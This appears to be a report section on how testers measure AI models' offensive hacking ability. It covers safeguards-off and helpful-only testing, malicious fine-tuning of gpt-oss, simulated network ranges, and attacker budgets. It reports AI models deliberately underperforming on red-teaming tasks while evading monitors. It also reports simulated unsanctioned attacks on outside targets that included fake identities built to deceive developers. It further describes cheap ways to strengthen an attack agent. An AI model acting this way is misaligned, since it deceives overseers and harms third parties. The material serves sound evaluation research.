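| Attack-tuned model | Removes refusals, then trains the model on hacking tasks | Almost none | Skills missing from the testers' training data |

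An early checkpoint avoids some refusals, but it is also unfinished. AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, its simulated corporate network. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the earlier checkpoint completed the network in three of ten runs and the newer one in six. That difference could be chance, but the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before, in three of ten runs. Testing only the earlier checkpoint would probably have led AISI to underestimate the model.

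*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made a helpful-only version of gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. OpenAI took the nearly finished model and added a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. The resulting model refused almost none of them. With a little tuning, it also kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Testers need to check that these scores hold, because a careless method could damage the model's skills while removing its refusals.

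### Why a refusal looks like a failure

Testers usually mark a hacking task as solved or unsolved, so a model that refuses the task gets the same score as one that tries and fails.

The clearest example comes from biology, where Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it not to refuse and gave it further training in biology and web browsing, it beat the human experts' baseline of about 20 per cent. Some of that gain came from the further training, but an assessor who saw only the score of zero would have badly underestimated the released model's underlying ability.

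Refusals used to matter much less in hacking tests. In 2025, gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's cyber tasks, and OpenAI's leading closed model, o3, refused only 0.7 per cent of them. Wallace and colleagues therefore used the production version of o3 for their hacking comparison, though they had used a helpful-only o3 for biology. By August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 2 per cent of OpenAI's advanced hacking requests even with its filters off. A test setup that worked well in 2025 could therefore hide most of what a 2026 model can do, at least when the request is openly offensive. Testers can reduce the problem by counting refusals separately from failures and rewording the tasks the model declined.

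A model can also hold back without refusing. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that Astra underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), when the company pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. Removing the filters doesn't prevent this, and it isn't clear that helpful-only training would.

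### What testers have switched off

In their report on Kimi K3, UK AISI and the US institute CAISI say they switch off the external safeguards on closed US models to reduce refusals and measure the models' maximum capability. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a network. The scores therefore compare what anyone could get from Kimi K3 with what only a few people could get from the American models. That comparison is sensible for a state that has a way around the American safeguards. For an ordinary customer, Kimi K3 may well be the more useful hacking tool despite its lower score, because it attempts tasks that the American models may refuse with their safeguards on.

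The AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different reason for turning off Astra's cyber classifiers before the model's release in September 2026. It was testing whether Astra would attack targets outside a test when told only to complete the test. The classifiers should block such attacks, so leaving them on would have hidden what the model tried to do. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that Astra attacked outside targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Its actions included creating fake identities to deceive software developers. OpenAI's own simulations, which were set up differently, had found no attempts by Astra to reach off-limits systems. If AISI's result holds outside simulations, a state that removes the classifiers to get more help would also lose a check on a model that may attack the wrong target.

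OpenAI tested Astra in different configurations and labelled them. It ran the jailbreak tests in Astra's system card with the external classifiers off, and it produced the exploit results published before the launch using the level of access that vetted Daybreak Blue customers get. Neither set of results describes the model that an ordinary customer uses.

### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, it tried to make the model dangerous through what Wallace and colleagues called malicious fine-tuning. Earlier developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues thought this was inadequate because a determined attacker would modify the weights.

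OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised training data, and a computing budget of at least $1 million. The attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but could do a lot of further training on it. This describes a capable state agency better than a criminal group, because the computing alone could use up the budget of an OC3 operation. OpenAI also used its own training software, which few attackers could match.

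For hacking, the researchers trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models in the release, on 264 capture-the-flag challenges in areas such as cryptography, website attacks and exploiting flaws in compiled programs. The model worked in a terminal with standard penetration-testing tools and could search the web. To stop it from copying published solutions, the researchers had o3 list websites that contained them, then blocked those sites. They held out a set of professional-level challenges for the final test, which also included five cyber ranges.

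The training made very little difference. gpt-oss's score on the professional challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and no model completed any of the ranges without hints. The researchers also tried training gpt-oss on successful solutions from a stronger model and having it choose the best of several next steps. Neither raised its score by more than four percentage points.

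Removing refusals couldn't help with tasks that the model had never refused. Web access barely helped either. The trained model didn't try to browse in 74 per cent of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4 per cent. It mostly failed for more general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools and giving up on promising ideas too early.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the modified model did not reach "High" cyber capability, the rating for models that would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

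This was a much better test of an open-weight release than a refusal rate, but it was not the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training set was fairly small and contained no real zero-days. Their agent software was also basic, and a state could improve on both the software and the training set.

Further training can add a lot of hacking ability. After much more post-training, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many exploit tasks as K3, even without the attack data. This took a developer's full effort rather than a short fine-tuning campaign, but a state with a cooperative developer could make a similar effort, and it would start from a far better model than gpt-oss.

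### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published the most striking safeguards-off result so far. It had built Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI worked on it with the security company SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Designing, building and securing it took five months.

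The AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim of its Zero Energy range as testing whether models could find and exploit a way through a network that followed many standard defensive practices. The models had no internet access or human help. AISI's earlier ranges contained a weak route for the model to find, but AISI planted none in Zero Energy.

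| Model | Result | Median time per successful run | Median cost per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No successful runs | – | – |

A twelfth run with GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

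GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which is enough to show that it succeeds most of the time on this network, but not that it always does. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. The difference from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, is too large to be explained by chance.

The Astra models' method of getting in surprised AISI as much as their score did. The models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before. The models couldn't have succeeded just by recognising a weakness that a test designer had left.

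AISI misconfigured the range, giving the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended. The models had no login credentials but effectively began as an attacker who already had a foothold inside the company. The result is therefore weak evidence that Astra could break into such a network from outside.

It is better evidence of what Astra could do once inside, and many real attackers start there, such as ransomware affiliates who buy footholds from access brokers. The Last Ones also begins after the attacker has reached the network. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of Zero Energy.

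The range had automated security controls but no security team to spot and respond to intruders. In a real company, someone might notice a 15-hour attack and stop it. The network was also smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users. The models therefore had less to search but also fewer weaknesses to find, such as an employee who might open a malicious attachment.

The AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off between 10 and 13 November. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that it launched the model with tighter limits on higher-risk cyber help.

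Thesis9 takes "safeguards off" to mean that neither the filters nor safety training restricted the model. AISI refers only to "cyber safeguards", which could mean just the filters. The difference hardly matters for the two Astra models, since any remaining refusals did not stop any of their completed runs. It matters more for GPT-5.6 Sol, which might have failed partly because it refused some steps.

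### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold and FrontierCyber

AISI says its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI gives a model this rating if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention.
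- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

Zero Energy bears mainly on the second condition, while OpenAI's own evidence bears more on the first. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, the Chrome exploit test. Because Astra might have seen some of the test's flaws in training, OpenAI assembled 20 newer ones. Astra exploited these far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led tests, Astra built a chain of exploits that took over a computer when a hardened browser opened a web page file. It also found a way to go from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

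Irregular, the security company behind the 2024 threat matrix, tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI and reached a more cautious conclusion. Its FrontierCyber suite gives the model a security objective on real, current software or hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, or 38 per cent, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 63 per cent of the Easy challenges, 30 per cent of the Medium and 39 per cent of the Hard. Neither model solved any in the top category, Elite.

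Astra still found several zero-days in the process. One let an attacker with network access run commands on servers running a popular open-source database. Another was in the JavaScript engine of a common browser. Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape it.

Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. This is consistent with OpenAI's rating if Astra can beat good ordinary defences but not the best ones. "Hardened" has no fixed meaning, and a well-designed corporate network, an up-to-date browser and an Elite challenge are all hardened to different degrees. OpenAI's first condition also requires success against many hardened systems, not all of them. Irregular doesn't say which version of Astra it tested, so trained refusals or filters may also have lowered Astra's score.

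In Irregular's tests, Astra succeeded 52 per cent of the time on tasks that involved evading security tools, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 51 per cent of the time. Astra was much better than Sol at finding and exploiting flaws but almost no better at hiding, which is especially relevant to espionage. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that hacking evaluations should include active defenders, because models may soon solve every range that lacks them. Astra solved the Zero Energy range very quickly, which makes the argument more pressing.

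### What a state could add

A test without safeguards can still understate what a well-equipped state could do with the same model. In Zero Energy, the models had to find every weakness themselves. An agency with a secret exploit for one of the company's products could have skipped much of that work. The agency could also train the model on its records of past break-ins, including real zero-days, which OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment lacked.

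Expert operators would help too. An experienced intruder could review Astra's work, as GTG-1002's operators did with Claude's, correct its mistakes and tell it when to hold back to avoid detection. A state's operators would probably add the most in stealth, given the flat evasion score.

No public test can include a state's secret exploits, so the size of the understatement is unknown. Zero Energy couldn't measure it anyway, because a model that succeeds in every run can't score higher. An agency's additions would show up only as a faster or cheaper attack. To measure what expert help adds, testers would need targets that the model usually fails to break into by itself, such as Irregular's Elite challenges.

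### States and criminals with less than Astra

For a state that has no frontier model, the same test overstates the danger. Russia, Iran and North Korea can't ask OpenAI for a version of Astra with its safeguards off. The best model they can download, Kimi K3.1 Pro, only matched a closed model from June 2026 on AISI's ranges. Their hackers could open accounts under false names, but they would face Astra's filters and OpenAI's monitoring. An assessor who applies the Zero Energy result to an Iranian unit is in effect assuming the unit has stolen the weights or got into a vetted account. That may be reasonable to prepare for, but the assessor should state the assumption.

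The result is also weak evidence of what a petty criminal could do with an ordinary account. Even an OC1 attacker could afford five attempts on Zero Energy at $168 a run, so the obstacle is the safeguards that AISI had switched off. Testers can only measure how well those safeguards work by leaving them on and trying to get past them.

Recent attacks don't seem to depend on frontier ability. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. The agency said AI was making attackers faster and more persistent, increasing the scale of their attacks and cutting their costs (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed these gains largely to widely available hacking frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new. A test of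 a good open-weight model inside such a framework would be far more informative about these attackers than Zero Energy.

### The case for testing without safeguards

Evaluators can defend switching off safeguards as a way to find out how much harm could result if the safeguards failed. They don't usually claim to be simulating a particular state. A developer needs to know the potential harm before it can decide how strong the safeguards must be. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, because tests had suggested that the model might be Critical. Testing only the production model might have shown little cause for concern, and would not have shown what a thief could do with the weights.

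The same result can serve as an upper bound for several kinds of attacker. Someone who steals the weights can run them without filters, while someone who finds a jailbreak gets at most the underlying model's full capability, and often less. In their biology tests, Wallace and colleagues treated a helpful-only o3 as the most an attacker could get from the commercial model, whether by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless ones.

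This reasoning works better for a helpful-only model than for one with only its filters off. If the tested model still refuses some tasks, a thief who trains the refusals away or a user with a good jailbreak could do better than the test result.

The upper bound also holds only for an attacker who puts in about as much effort as the testers did. AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the model could probably do more with better tools or further training. The results can still serve as an upper bound for a jailbreaker with the testers' tools and budget, who should do no better than they did, but a state with a larger budget and its own specialists might exceed it.

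Perhaps the most practical reason to run these tests is that open-weight models may later reach the same capabilities. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so if open-weight models stay about five months behind on AISI's ranges, then around February 2027 people could download a model that solves Zero Energy. OpenAI's filters wouldn't apply to that model, though the cost and skill needed to run it may still be obstacles for some criminals.

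## Matching the testers' effort to the attacker's resources

A test result reflects both the model and the testers' effort. In September 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen ranked 18 American and Chinese models on hacking. Each model entered commands one at a time on a machine it could attack from, without the tools and supporting software that attackers normally add. Half the score came from finding flaws in compiled programs, and half from how far the model got into a defended corporate network.

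Claude Mythos came first in Booz Allen's AI threat ranking with a score of 80, while Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. But Sonnet 5 rivalled Mythos once Booz Allen gave it a harness, a program that connects a model to hacking tools and keeps it on task, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* (2026). Booz Allen published the ranking alongside a product meant to disrupt autonomous attacks, so it had a commercial reason to stress the danger. Even if the harness closed only half the gap, though, Sonnet 5's first score would be a poor guide to what an attacker with a harness could do.

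Attackers also use whatever money, time and skill they have to get the best out of a model. A test is therefore most informative about attackers who can put in roughly as much effort as the testers did.

### Five ways to improve the same model

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how far an attacker could improve a hacking agent with very little computing power. The researchers, mostly at Princeton, assumed that the attacker had no help from experts or stronger models. That left five options:

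- More attempts: the attacker runs the agent again until it succeeds.
- Longer runs: the agent can take more steps before it has to stop.
- Better prompts: after each failure, the model reviews what went wrong and adds advice to its instructions for the next attempt.
- Further training: the attacker trains the model on its own successful attempts at practice tasks.
- A better agent program: the model proposes new ways to organise the agent's work, and the attacker keeps whichever does best on practice tasks.

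Wei and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model from 2024, on three sets of capture-the-flag challenges. InterCode CTF comes from a competition for high school students, NYU CTF has 200 challenges from a university competition, and Cybench draws on four other competitions. More attempts and longer runs raised the scores on all three, though each addition helped less than the one before. Longer runs sometimes didn't help because the agent kept repeating the same command.

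The researchers tried the other three methods only on InterCode CTF, using 54 tasks for practice and 36 for the final test. With one attempt of up to 20 steps, the unimproved agent solved 58 per cent of the test tasks on average. They then gave the attacker eight hours on one H100 chip, which cost less than $36. The best method raised the agent's score by more than 40 per cent, to over 81 per cent of the tasks.

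Better prompts helped most. Further training also helped, even though the model had only 33 successful attempts to learn from. But training it for twice as long made its solutions less varied, so extra attempts were less useful.

This was an early result on a model that is now old, and the 40 per cent improvement amounts to about eight more tasks from a high school competition. The comparison also favours the attacker, because the baseline agent was allowed one attempt per task and the improved agent was allowed several.

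Results on newer models support parts of the argument. Tests with Booz Allen's harness suggest that a better agent program can still make a very large difference, and the AI Security Institute has found that longer runs help recent models more than older ones. The evidence on further training is mixed. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning barely raised gpt-oss's score on professional-level challenges, whereas Wei and colleagues tested their model on easier tasks that resembled its training tasks. Cheap training may therefore help mostly with the kind of work the attacker can practise.

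### How repeated attempts add up

If a model has a chance p of succeeding in one attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time looks almost harmless in a single attempt. With 12 attempts, it has about a 46 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and with 100 attempts the chance is over 99 per cent. An attacker who wants to be 95 per cent sure of success needs 59 attempts.

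Developers have used very different numbers of attempts. Wei and colleagues list 12 for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and 30 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model with a 5 per cent chance per attempt would have a 46 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts and a 79 per cent chance in 30.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, with the same chance of success each time, which is often untrue. Suppose a model succeeds in 5 per cent of its attempts across 20 tasks. It might have a 5 per cent chance at every task, in which case 100 attempts at each would solve nearly all of them. Or it might solve one task every time and never solve the other 19, in which case more attempts would add nothing.

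Testers can avoid this mistake by working out the chance for each task separately before they average. Wei and colleagues normally ran each task 12 times. If c of those runs succeeded, the chance that k runs picked at random from the 12 include at least one success is:

P = 1 − C(12 − c, k) ÷ C(12, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things from n. If the model solved a task once in 12 runs, it has a 42 per cent chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. A task it never solved counts as zero, even though the model might have solved it on the fortieth try.

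The attacker also has to recognise which attempt worked. This is usually easy in hacking. For example, a stolen password either opens the account or doesn't, so an agent can check its own results and try again without a person watching.

### Why a live network allows fewer attempts

Some hacking work is easy to repeat. An attacker who has downloaded a program can search it for flaws a thousand times on their own computer. The program will be the same each time, and its owner never learns about the failed attempts.

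A live network changes in response to an attack. A login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords, and a site may block the attacker's address after a clumsy attempt to break into its database. Either response makes the next attempt harder or impossible. Wei and colleagues set k to 1 for such targets.

In practice the number of attempts depends on how likely a failure is to give the attacker away. If each failed attempt has a chance d of getting the attacker shut out for good, the chance of ever succeeding, however many attempts the attacker can afford, is:

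P = p ÷ (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success and each failure has a 20 per cent chance of ending the campaign, the attacker eventually succeeds only 21 per cent of the time. If half of all failures end the campaign, the figure falls to about 10 per cent. The attacker can improve these odds by using a stealthier agent, but not by paying for more attempts.

Stealth has hardly improved, though. On Irregular's short tasks, GPT-6 Astra was barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading security tools, although the success rate for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85 per cent with Sol to 100 per cent with Astra.

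An attacker can get around the limit by rehearsing on a copy, as the Changsha group did with network appliances. Once the code works reliably there, the attacker may need only one attempt on the real target. Anyone can rehearse on free software, but building a copy of a whole corporate network requires good intelligence about the victim, expensive equipment and skilled people. A state at OC4 can build one for an important target, but a petty criminal can't.

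Many criminals don't care whom they rob, so they can also spread their attempts across many victims. Someone with a 5 per cent chance against each of 100 poorly defended companies will almost certainly get into at least one, even with a single try at each. A spy who needs the files of one particular ministry can't move on to another victim, so repeated attempts on live targets help a state with one target less than they help an indiscriminate criminal.

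The range results from the AI Security Institute (AISI) are closest to the rehearsal case, because each run starts from a fresh copy of the network and setting off alarms carries no penalty. A model that completes a range in three of ten runs might succeed in far fewer than three of ten real attacks, where someone may respond to the first alarm.

### What larger token budgets reveal

Testers also have to decide how long to let a model work. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported experiments in which AISI and Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. Both used software that condensed the model's earlier work so that it could keep track of a long session.

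Older models tended to get stuck early, so a larger token budget mostly wasted money. Models from November 2025 onwards could make good use of 10 to 50 times the budgets then typical. They solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

AISI found that the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. Going from 25 million to 50 million tokens adds about as much as going from 50 million to 100 million, even though the second increase uses twice as many extra tokens. An attacker with ten times the money therefore has a success rate that is higher, but less than ten times as high.

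A later analysis, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, expressed the effect in human working time. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models were 80 per cent reliable on narrow hacking tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, the same models were as reliable on tasks that take about 14 hours. A reader who saw only the first figure would greatly underestimate what they can do.

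A low token budget affects the hardest tasks most, because long tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent needs millions of tokens to do work that takes a skilled human an hour, and billions for work that takes a week. A low cap can also hide progress. Over the past year, the estimated trend in the length of tasks the best models can complete was about 60 per cent steeper with a cap of 50 million tokens than with one of 2.5 million.

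AISI still uses the 2.5-million cap for some purposes, because without it the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the length of task at which they start to fail. The cap lets AISI compare models, but the resulting scores are a poor estimate of what any of them could do for an attacker.

The effect is clearest on a long attack. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that with 100 million tokens, the largest budget it covers, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16. Mythos Preview was still making progress when its budget ran out, and AISI expected it to do better with more. With a limit of 10 million tokens, testers would have concluded that no model could take over the network.

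More tokens can help against a live target too. An agent can use them to plan and check its work without setting off alarms before it touches the victim's network. But AISI found that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, and an intruder often can't tell whether the defenders have noticed. Extra tokens are therefore likely to improve an attacker's exploit code more than their stealth.

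### Which attackers a test budget excludes

These budgets are surprisingly small in dollars. The table compares the cost of several tests with the budgets in RAND's tiers. It includes only computing costs, not salaries, equipment or anything else the operation needs.

| Test | Approximate computing cost | Lowest tier that could pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at an AISI narrow task, up to 50 million tokens | $10 on average, under $60 at most | OC1 |
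| Wei and colleagues' eight GPU-hours | Under $36 | OC1 |
| Ten range runs of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6 | $850 | OC1, barely |
| Twelve Zero Energy runs with GPT-6.2 Astra | $2,000 | OC2 |
| Part of OpenAI's automated search for Astra jailbreaks, at $1 per GPU-hour | $200,000 | OC3 |
| The attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss | At least $1 million | OC4, or OC3 with nothing left over |

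Almost any attacker could pay for one long run. The cost starts to exclude petty criminals when a task needs many long runs or a single enormous one. AISI cites a software-building test on which a recent model used up to a billion tokens. One attempt of that size would cost about $850 at the Opus price, which is most of an OC1 attacker's budget. It would cost about $12 at the DeepSeek V4-Pro price, though the cheaper model might not succeed.

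Converting tokens to dollars can greatly overstate the cost if it ignores the discount for repeated text. In *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, Crosley originally put the cost of one 100-million-token run with Mythos Preview at $12,500. That figure was based on the output price of $125 per million for every token, and Crosley later called it an upper limit rather than the actual cost. Most of an agent's tokens are input, which cost $25 per million before any discount.

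Suppose that 95 million of the tokens were repeated input, 4 million were new input and 1 million were output. If repeated input cost a tenth of the normal price, as it does on Moonshot's service, the run would cost about $460. Ten runs would then cost $4,600 instead of $125,000, so an OC2 attacker could afford them and they would no longer require an OC3 budget.

Irregular has proposed cost per success as a better measure of what an attack costs. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 an attempt and a 5 per cent success rate, each success costs $200 on average. Cost per success is high when attempts are too short to succeed, falls as they get longer, and rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong. An attacker who knows which length gives the lowest cost per success can stop hopeless attempts early and spend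 the money on new ones.

Testers may also make fewer attempts at a task than a petty criminal could. AISI's comparison of open-weight and closed models gave each model five attempts at every task, because it had dozens of tasks to pay for. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of success per attempt, it has only a 23 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. A criminal interested in only one task could spend $1,000 on 100 attempts at it. Testers with too small a budget can therefore underestimate the danger from weak attackers as well as from states, at least for tasks the attacker can repeat in private.

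### What developers say about effort

Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), testers should fine-tune the model for the ability being tested or give it prompts, tools and other agents that improve its performance. The resources they use should be "extrapolated out to those available to actors" in the relevant threat models. Microsoft therefore has to estimate what an intelligence agency's spending would achieve, without having to spend that much itself.

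That standard is sensible but hard to apply. AISI's curves give some basis for extrapolating from 50 million tokens to 100 million, but much less for predicting what a hundred specialists with secret exploits could do in a year. Microsoft's published framework also doesn't specify a budget for the attackers, so outsiders can't check whether Microsoft's testers did enough.

Microsoft reassesses its most advanced models at least every six months to account for better tools and further training. It also screens a model again after its own substantial fine-tuning, defined as fine-tuning that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The eight GPU-hours that Wei and colleagues used fall far below that threshold for any model large enough to be useful in an attack. The threshold may help a company decide when it has effectively built a new model, but it would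 miss the improvements attackers can make with little computing power.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers instead try to detect whether a model has reached a defined level of dangerous ability. For biology, the "High" level refers to help for a novice with basic technical training, so testers know whom to imagine. The cybersecurity levels describe what the model can attack and how much of the work it can automate. They don't specify an attacker, so testers have no attacker's budget to match.

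According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI treats the result of any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on those abilities. If OpenAI suspects a model of deliberately underperforming, its framework calls for a method that overcomes this or for a cautious upper estimate. For gpt-oss, OpenAI went further and specified an attacker with a computing budget of at least $1 million.

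Even that test had a tight schedule. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods and made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI had asked only for improvements that it could make within 14 business days using data it could obtain, whereas an OC4 operation has a year. A company may have only a few weeks for testing before a release, but a test that short is better evidence of what a hurried attacker could do than of what a patient state could do.

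Zhang recommends that developers define the attacker before testing starts, much as medical researchers publish their analysis plans before a trial. This would stop a developer from looking at a worrying result and then deciding that no real attacker would try so hard. It would also let readers see which attackers a reassuring result doesn't cover.

### Too little effort, and too much

If testers put in too little effort, they may conclude that a model can't do something that a state could make it do. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent of the time with 50 million. That difference could lead a developer to strengthen its safeguards or the security around its weights. Zhang quotes the machine learning researcher David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but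 not that it is safe. When a model fails a task, it may only be because the testers stopped too soon.

The opposite mistake is to credit the model with the testers' own skill. Security specialists choose the tools, write the instructions, notice when a command has hung and know which results to distrust. If they report that the model can break into a network, that doesn't show that a beginner with the same model could do so. A developer that made this mistake might block useful work by defenders to stop novices who couldn't have carried out the attack anyway.

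Attackers who lack expert skills can still benefit from experts' work if it can be copied. Booz Allen's specialists had the skill to equip Sonnet 5 with a working harness, but anyone who obtained such a harness, a good prompt or a fine-tuned model could use it. Attackers already use widely available hacking frameworks, so testers who assume that petty criminals have only a bare model are probably underestimating them.

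Judgement during an attack is harder to copy. A program can set time limits on commands, but it can't reliably alert a beginner when the agent has invented a password or the defenders have gone suspiciously quiet. If testers step in during a run, they should record when and why, so that an assessor can discount those runs when judging what attackers without similar help could do. Trials with novices could show how well they manage with the packaged tools alone.

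Missing a real danger is usually worse for a model's developer than overstating one, because the developer can add refusals and remove them later but can't undo an attack. This is a reason to put a lot of effort into testing, but not to assume that every attacker could match the highest score. AISI recommends reporting how the success rate changes with the budget instead of a single score. An assessor could then look up the approximate success rate for a budget of $1,000 or $10,000, as long as the testers also report which tools and human help they used.

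### Do testers try less hard with open-weight models?

Critics could object that testers in some published comparisons of open-weight and closed models put less work into the open ones. AISI partly concedes this, saying it made no specific effort to get the best out of GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro in July. Booz Allen gave its harness to Sonnet 5, a closed model, and has not tested any open-weight model with an optimised harness. It still says its results strongly suggest that fully capable combinations of the two already exist.

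Unequal testing effort could make the gap look wider than it is. When every model in Booz Allen's test had the same bare setup, Kimi K3 scored 38, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on 36, though well behind Mythos. But more effort might also help the closed models. AISI found that newer models gain more from large budgets, and the best closed models are usually the most advanced. Token limits don't seem to have distorted AISI's July comparison, since the result was the same with larger budgets.

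It isn't obvious what equal effort would mean. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), guidance from an industry body, recommends both drawing out a model's abilities properly and using consistent methods across models. These goals can conflict, because a prompt or agent program that works well with Claude may work badly with GLM-5.2. Using the same setup for both is consistent but may favour the model it was designed for.

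Equal token budgets also cost different amounts with different models. One 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.5 costs $85, which would buy an attacker 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If V4-Pro had a 5 per cent chance of completing a repeatable task on each run, 71 runs would give it a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. The extra runs wouldn't help with a step that V4-Pro can never complete, and it fell well short of Opus 4.5 on AISI's range. But for a criminal with a fixed budget, a comparison at equal cost is more realistic than one at equal tokens.

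Testers have good reason to work harder on open-weight models than on closed ones. Attackers can keep improving an open-weight model and the software around it for as long as they like, and its developer can't recall it. The developer therefore needs to find those improvements before it publishes the weights.

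## Which model condition to test for each kind of attacker

Testers need to decide who the attacker is before they can match their effort to the attacker's resources. Most AI developers haven't defined their attackers in any detail, at least in public.

### How developers describe cyber attackers

Zhang collected the safety policies that twelve frontier developers had published by 21 April 2026 and copied out every description of an attacker. Five of the twelve, including Anthropic and Nvidia, didn't describe a cyber attacker. Amazon's policy refers to "a moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. Microsoft's mentions "a well-resourced and expert actor" but doesn't define either adjective.

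Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, gave the most precise description of an attacker, as "a talented Computer Science undergrad level malicious actor" who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Testers could design an evaluation around that person, but the combination is unlikely because anyone with $1 million could hire professionals. Zhang found almost no comparable descriptions from DeepSeek, MiniMax and other major developers of open-weight models, the kind attackers can modify most freely.

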